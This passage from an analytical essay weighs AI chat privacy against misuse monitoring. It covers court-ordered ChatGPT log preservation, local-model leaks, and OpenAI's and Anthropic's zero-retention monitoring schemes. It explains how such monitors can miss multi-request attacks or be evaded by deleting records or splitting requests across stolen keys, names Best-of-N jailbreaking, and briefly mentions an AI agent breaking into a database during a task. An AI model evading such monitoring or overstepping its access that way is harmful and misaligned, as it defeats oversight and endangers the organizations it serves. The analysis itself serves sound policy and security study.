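The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9, ended that duty as of September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites that the news organizations had named. An American who deleted a chat in June 2025 could therefore still have a copy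 in OpenAI's storage. OpenAI says only a small, audited legal and security team can access the stored logs.

The plaintiffs have since obtained access to other chats. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that on January 5 the court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes tight controls on what the newspaper can copy. In March a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Removing names helps, but what people write about often identifies them.

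For a business that mainly fears training and leaks, a good contract seems to be enough, and it gives the business a much stronger model than it could run on a laptop. OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt from the preservation order. Customers with zero data retention were also exempt, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. A contract gives weaker protection against courts, because the Enterprise exemption held only after the judge confirmed it at a hearing, and a different judge might not have. An individual with a ChatGPT subscription cannot negotiate such terms.

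### Gladstein's dissident

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues that some people cannot safely rely on a company's promise of privacy. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), he imagines a dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, with one night to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the provider can read her prompts, her government can ask the provider for them, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. She may also be unable to open an account, because closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank. With an open-weight model, she can plan the protest on her own laptop.

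Gladstein opens with an activist who downloads a personal assistant and has a protest organized by dawn. He calls open weights "the only way" for her to use AI without leaking information to the regime. But he concedes that local AI is at an early stage and that phone-sized models "aren't powerful enough to run the personal agents that activists need," so the opening scene is somewhat optimistic, at least for an activist who only has a phone.

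Gladstein's own organization, the Human Rights Foundation, describes other options in *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (2025). These include proxies, which mix a user's prompts with other people's before passing them to a provider, and secure enclaves, sealed hardware that processes encrypted conversations. The foundation considers local use the most private option but warns that personal hardware runs only smaller, less capable models. The enclave services it describes work only with open models, so Gladstein is right that the dissident benefits from open weights even when she doesn't run them herself.

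Shevlane was thinking of governments as customers when he suggested that developers could refuse to serve repressive ones. Gladstein is thinking of governments that read other people's chats, and a provider that refused to serve the secret police could still hold the records they want.

Open release helps dissidents, but the police can download the same weights. The effect of refusing the police access depends on what other tools they can get. The foundation's newsletter describes Myanmar's military regime using surveillance systems from Chinese firms, which an American developer's refusal would not affect. Refusal might matter more to a government with no other supplier, though neither Shevlane nor Gladstein gives an example of such a government.

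The dissident can draft a plan with a model small enough to run on her laptop, while the fears about hacking concern larger models like GLM-5.3. If developers withheld only the largest models, she would lose little at first. But the agents that Gladstein wants for activists need more capable models, and if developers released those for her to run, attackers could use them too.

### Where local privacy fails

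Running a model locally doesn't protect prompts if someone has compromised the laptop. Spyware that records the screen or keyboard captures a prompt wherever the model runs. Less powerful programs can find prompts too. Ibrahim and colleagues put a random code in each prompt, searched the computer's memory after the model had answered, and found 13 or 14 readable copies of the code. When twelve users took turns on one server, the memory still held prompts from eleven of them. After the server program stopped, the copies were no longer in the memory they examined, so quitting the program helps.

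By default, LM Studio also wrote prompts to an ordinary text file, where Ibrahim and colleagues could read them days later. Switching off one setting and restarting the application stopped this. They found no such file from Ollama. For a dissident whose laptop the police might seize, a log on the disk is probably a greater danger than traces in memory.

A local model can also send information out when the user connects it to other tools. If it searches the web, the search service receives the query, which may reveal what the conversation is about. Ollama offers web search and cloud models that run on its own servers. Ollama says it does not store, log or train on cloud prompts, but the user is trusting a provider again. The OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD setting turns off both features.

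Some owners open their servers to the whole internet, which takes one change to Ollama's default address. They may only want to reach the model from another device. SentinelLABS counted 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days, though they were not all online at once. The scan saw 36% of them only once, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Ibrahim and colleagues found 32,723 on one day, July 4, 2026.

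A stranger who finds an open server can use the model at the owner's expense. This doesn't necessarily reveal the owner's past conversations, but if the model can search the owner's documents, the stranger can ask it to summarize them. Passwords don't always prevent one user from reading another's conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues found a flaw in llama.cpp that let one authorized user load another's saved conversation, and exploiting it worked in all 200 of their trials. The flaw affects only shared servers set up to save conversations, such as one an office might install to keep its prompts away from outside companies.

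## Monitoring for misuse without the provider holding the conversations

A business that needs a stronger model than its own computers can run has to send its prompts to a provider. It can ask for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that ZDR hid too much misuse, and each built a system that looks for misuse without showing the conversations to company staff. Shevlane had left open how a developer could monitor users and still respect their privacy, and these systems are commercial attempts to do both.

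### A pattern across several requests

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of the problem. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in another conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools can spot it. A student or a network administrator might ask either question, but someone who asks both may be preparing an attack. The example appears in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* and, more fully, in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

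Under ordinary ZDR, the provider's software checks each request as it arrives and keeps no record of it, so it can't combine evidence from several requests. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a thousand is an attacker, and that attackers are five times as likely as other users to send any given question of this kind. After one question, the chance that the sender is an attacker is about 0.5%, far too low to justify blocking anyone. After five, it is about 76% if each question counts as independent evidence, but without a record of the earlier questions the software's estimate would still be 0.5%. In reality the questions aren't independent, because a hired security tester would probably send all five. The true figure would therefore be lower than 76%, and somebody would still have to find out who the user is.

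Detecting other kinds of misuse also requires records of past activity. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Use of a stolen API key is hard to notice without a record of how the key's owner normally behaves.

### What ZDR leaves out

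Zero data retention (ZDR) has always had exceptions. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and customers need OpenAI's approval to opt out. Even for customers who have opted out, some features store data because they can't work otherwise. Files that a customer uploads for repeated use stay on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes them or they expire, and Anthropic has a similar exception.

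OpenAI searches for child sexual abuse material even under zero data retention (ZDR). If the software flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, whatever privacy arrangement the customer has. That review can prevent mistaken reports, but it also means that if a hospital sends clinical photographs of children, an OpenAI employee might see one.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. The rule overrode existing zero-data-retention arrangements for these models only. Customers who used the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud also had to accept retention, but their data stayed with the cloud company. Consumer plans didn't change, because Anthropic already kept those conversations.

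By default, no Anthropic staff could read the retained data. If software flagged a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that reviewers could not alter would record the access. Anthropic deleted everything after 30 days except flagged material and anything the law required it to keep. In Houze's example, software could connect the user's questions, and an Anthropic reviewer could then read them and judge whether the user was a tester or a thief. The legal exception would cover a preservation order like the one OpenAI received.

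In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. This is too strong as a general statement of the law, since the GDPR allows companies to have outside firms process data under contract. The Next Web's description of such retention as "awkward to sign off" seems closer.

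Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the customers' more specific complaints. A bank that lets another company store its data has to notify its own customers and amend contracts. Many firms must also follow rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Those rules don't allow an Anthropic reviewer to see it, so better encryption would not have resolved that complaint.

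On September 1 Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ordinary ZDR. Other customers stayed under the 30-day rule.

The temporary arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasoning. In the same announcement, the company wrote that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it was "not sufficient" against the most sophisticated misuse, yet it allowed this for months on the models that had prompted the rule. It may have judged that banks and hospitals were unlikely to attack anyone, though thieves can steal their keys, or it may have been losing too many customers, as it had feared. Either way, it must not have considered the risk urgent enough to make large customers wait.

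### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had moved first, previewing Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). PSP looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays in storage the customer controls. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal interpreted this as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

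*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective, describes how OpenAI monitors for misuse without holding the conversations. OpenAI's software still screens each request. If a classifier refers an exchange for further checks, or a sampling rule picks it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and saves them in the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index of where the records are, but no copy of them.

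When the software finds a worrying pattern, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the alert, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert, can investigate in its own systems, and can choose to share the conversations if it wants to appeal.

The selection step could be a weakness in Houze's example. If each question looks like ordinary research, the classifier may not refer any of them, and detection then depends on the random sample. If that sample were 5%, to take an illustrative rate, a user who sent twenty such questions would have about a 26% chance of having two or more stored, the minimum needed to show a pattern. OpenAI could set the classifier to refer anything that touches on hacking, which would catch more attackers but store more of the honest researchers' work.

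OpenAI's API documentation also lets it withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. Under one of the fallback arrangements, Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content itself in encrypted form and bars its staff from reading it unless the law requires them to. Under another, Safety Retention, it can keep flagged content and have people read it if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore closer than the August coverage suggested. The difference is that Anthropic applied retention with human review to every ZDR customer of its strongest models, while OpenAI reserves it for customers it has concerns about.

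The phased rollout began on September 22, according to Convective. OpenAI produced the technical white paper it had promised, and by late November its API documentation referred customers to an appendix of that paper and to a setup guide for PSP.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

EFS also stores the conversations in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer can hold the encryption keys, control access and keep its own audit log. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. This seems more complete than OpenAI's mixture of referrals and samples, and if the window covers all traffic, the software is more likely to connect several questions that each look innocent.

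If the software connects them, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, and that the customer's security team can feed it into its existing security alert system. The team then has to look up the conversations in its own storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. The firm also pays its cloud company for the storage.

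Anthropic made customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review separate options. If a customer declines fully automated review, Anthropic's own reviewers could presumably still see its conversations.

EFS entered public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, November 24, 2026). It works with Claude bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's or Google's cloud, and support for Microsoft's was still to come. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the monitoring software and the data never leaves its systems. There seem to be no public figures on how many customers use EFS or PSP, or on how much misuse either has detected.

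The main arrangements compare as follows:

| | Per-request screening with ZDR | Anthropic's 30-day retention | PSP with ZDR | EFS with all options on | Local inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | Nowhere after processing, with exceptions | Anthropic's servers or a cloud company's | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's cloud storage | User's disk, if the user keeps it |
| Who holds the keys | Nobody needs any | Provider, or eligible customers who ask | Customer; OpenAI's key alone is not enough | Customer | User |
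| What examines it | Provider's software, one request at a time | Anthropic's software, across requests | OpenAI's software, across requests | Anthropic's or the cloud company's software, across requests | Nothing, unless the user installs it |
| Who gets the alert | Provider | Anthropic | Customer in full; OpenAI the category and severity | Customer | Nobody |
| Who can investigate | Customer, if it kept records | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer; OpenAI if the customer shares | Customer | Whoever has the computer |
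| Who can cut off access | Provider | Anthropic | OpenAI | Customer, for its own users; Anthropic's role is unclear | Nobody |

### When the customer is the attacker

How well these systems work depends on who is asking the questions. If Houze's user is a bank employee, or a thief with the bank's API key, the bank's security team is a good recipient for the alert. It can find out whose account sent the questions and whether that person had a legitimate reason, and it can disable the key in minutes. The bank may do better here than Anthropic's investigators, who would have to guess at much of this.

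The bank would also want to know if an AI agent broke into an internal database while trying to finish a task. Both companies designed their systems to catch such behavior as well as deliberate misuse, and here too the customer has a strong reason to act on the alert.

If the attacker owns the business that holds the account, the alert goes to them. OpenAI still learns through PSP that there has been, for example, severe cyber misuse, and can close the account. But if the owner appeals and says the questions were security research, OpenAI has to judge the claim from conversations that the owner selected. The owner could also delete the stored records. OpenAI's index might then show that records were missing, which would be suspicious, but it would not show what the owner had asked.

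EFS looks weaker here. Anthropic wrote that flags go "directly to the customer" and did not explain who would suspend a customer that ignored them. Anthropic controls the service, so it can presumably close an account, but it needs to know when to do so. It could receive a copy of every Safety Case without breaking its promise to customers, because a Safety Case contains no conversations. That would fix much of the problem with little loss of privacy.

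The providers' main defense against malicious customers is choosing who gets these arrangements. Most of the criminals in Anthropic's threat report would have struggled to pass as a regulated bank. Selection is a weaker safeguard when the customer is a software company that builds products on Claude and resells access. The reseller's users send the requests, but the alert goes to the reseller, which may know little about them. An attacker could also split the questions between keys stolen from two companies. Each company's storage would then hold half the pattern, and neither provider said in its announcement whether the software may compare different customers' records.

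Even when the alert is right, OpenAI's staff know only its category and severity. They can stop the user but can't warn the company whose software the user was asking about, because they don't know which company it is. Anthropic's investigators, who read the conversations, could warn victims. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research argues that ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

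### How much privacy the customer gets

Anthropic has described EFS as giving "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", as quoted by CX Today. This is an exaggeration, because ordinary ZDR left no archive after the provider had answered. Under EFS and PSP the customer has an archive, which hackers can try to steal and courts can demand from the customer. Another month of encrypted records may not matter much to a bank that already keeps years of sensitive ones, but a small law firm that chose ZDR to avoid having any record would now have one.

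The provider's software also keeps reading the conversations. Customer-held keys don't prevent this, as OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* shows for a related encryption feature. The customer has a master key that OpenAI never sees, and this key locks the other keys that OpenAI uses to encrypt the data. To read the data, OpenAI's software sends a request to the customer's key service to unlock the relevant key, then decrypts the data. The customer can refuse, which makes the stored data unreadable, but while it agrees, the text is readable inside OpenAI's systems, as it must be for the software to look for patterns.

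A customer can't fully verify the promise that no employee can look at its conversations. It can check its own key service for unexpected requests, but it can't see what OpenAI's or Anthropic's software does with the text after decrypting it. Gogia thinks systems like PSP are entirely feasible and that the hard part is verifying them.

Most individuals don't get even this promise. According to Axios, PSP does not cover ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans, and EFS is for organizations. With a personal subscription, Gladstein's dissident would still have her conversations stored on the provider's servers.

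### Hardware that proves what it is running

Confidential computing could replace some of this trust. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer normally decrypts the data to work on it, and an administrator can then read it in memory. In confidential computing, the processor isolates a program and encrypts its memory so that the administrator can't read it.

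The customer still needs to know which program the processor has loaded. With remote attestation, the processor computes a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the program's code. It signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has approved. Its key service unlocks the data only if the two hashes match.

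A bank could use secure hardware to make sure that only the approved monitoring program read the questions in Houze's example. If the program could output only a category and a severity, the bank would no longer have to rely on OpenAI's assurance that employees can't see the rest. Trask and colleagues wanted to achieve the same result with cryptography in 2020, but their methods were too slow. Secure hardware is much faster, but the bank has to trust the company that made the chip, and researchers have broken several such designs.

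Attestation proves which code is running, but someone still has to read that code to check that it leaks nothing. Providers have a reason to keep their classifiers secret, because attackers with a copy could practice on it until it flagged none of their questions. An independent auditor might inspect the code in confidence, though the customer would then have to trust the auditor. Attestation also doesn't measure how many attackers the program misses. The model itself processes the prompts as readable text, so attesting only the monitor would leave the larger system unchecked.

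Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argued for this approach at the 2026 USENIX Security conference. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, he proposed that encryption, confidential computing and attestation could support safety checks without routine human access, and give stronger guarantees than a policy can. He called it an open area and listed unsolved difficulties, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because the provider wants to change its classifier within hours when a new kind of attack appears, but every change produces a new hash, and a careful customer will want to inspect the new version before unlocking any data for it.

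OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention attestation when they announced PSP and EFS, so Tetali's talk is better evidence of what OpenAI may do later than of what customers can verify today. Attestation also would not provide oversight of people who run open-weight models at home. A developer could ship a locked model that works only alongside an attested monitor, a stronger version of Shevlane's local deployment, but anyone who already has the weights can run them without the monitor.
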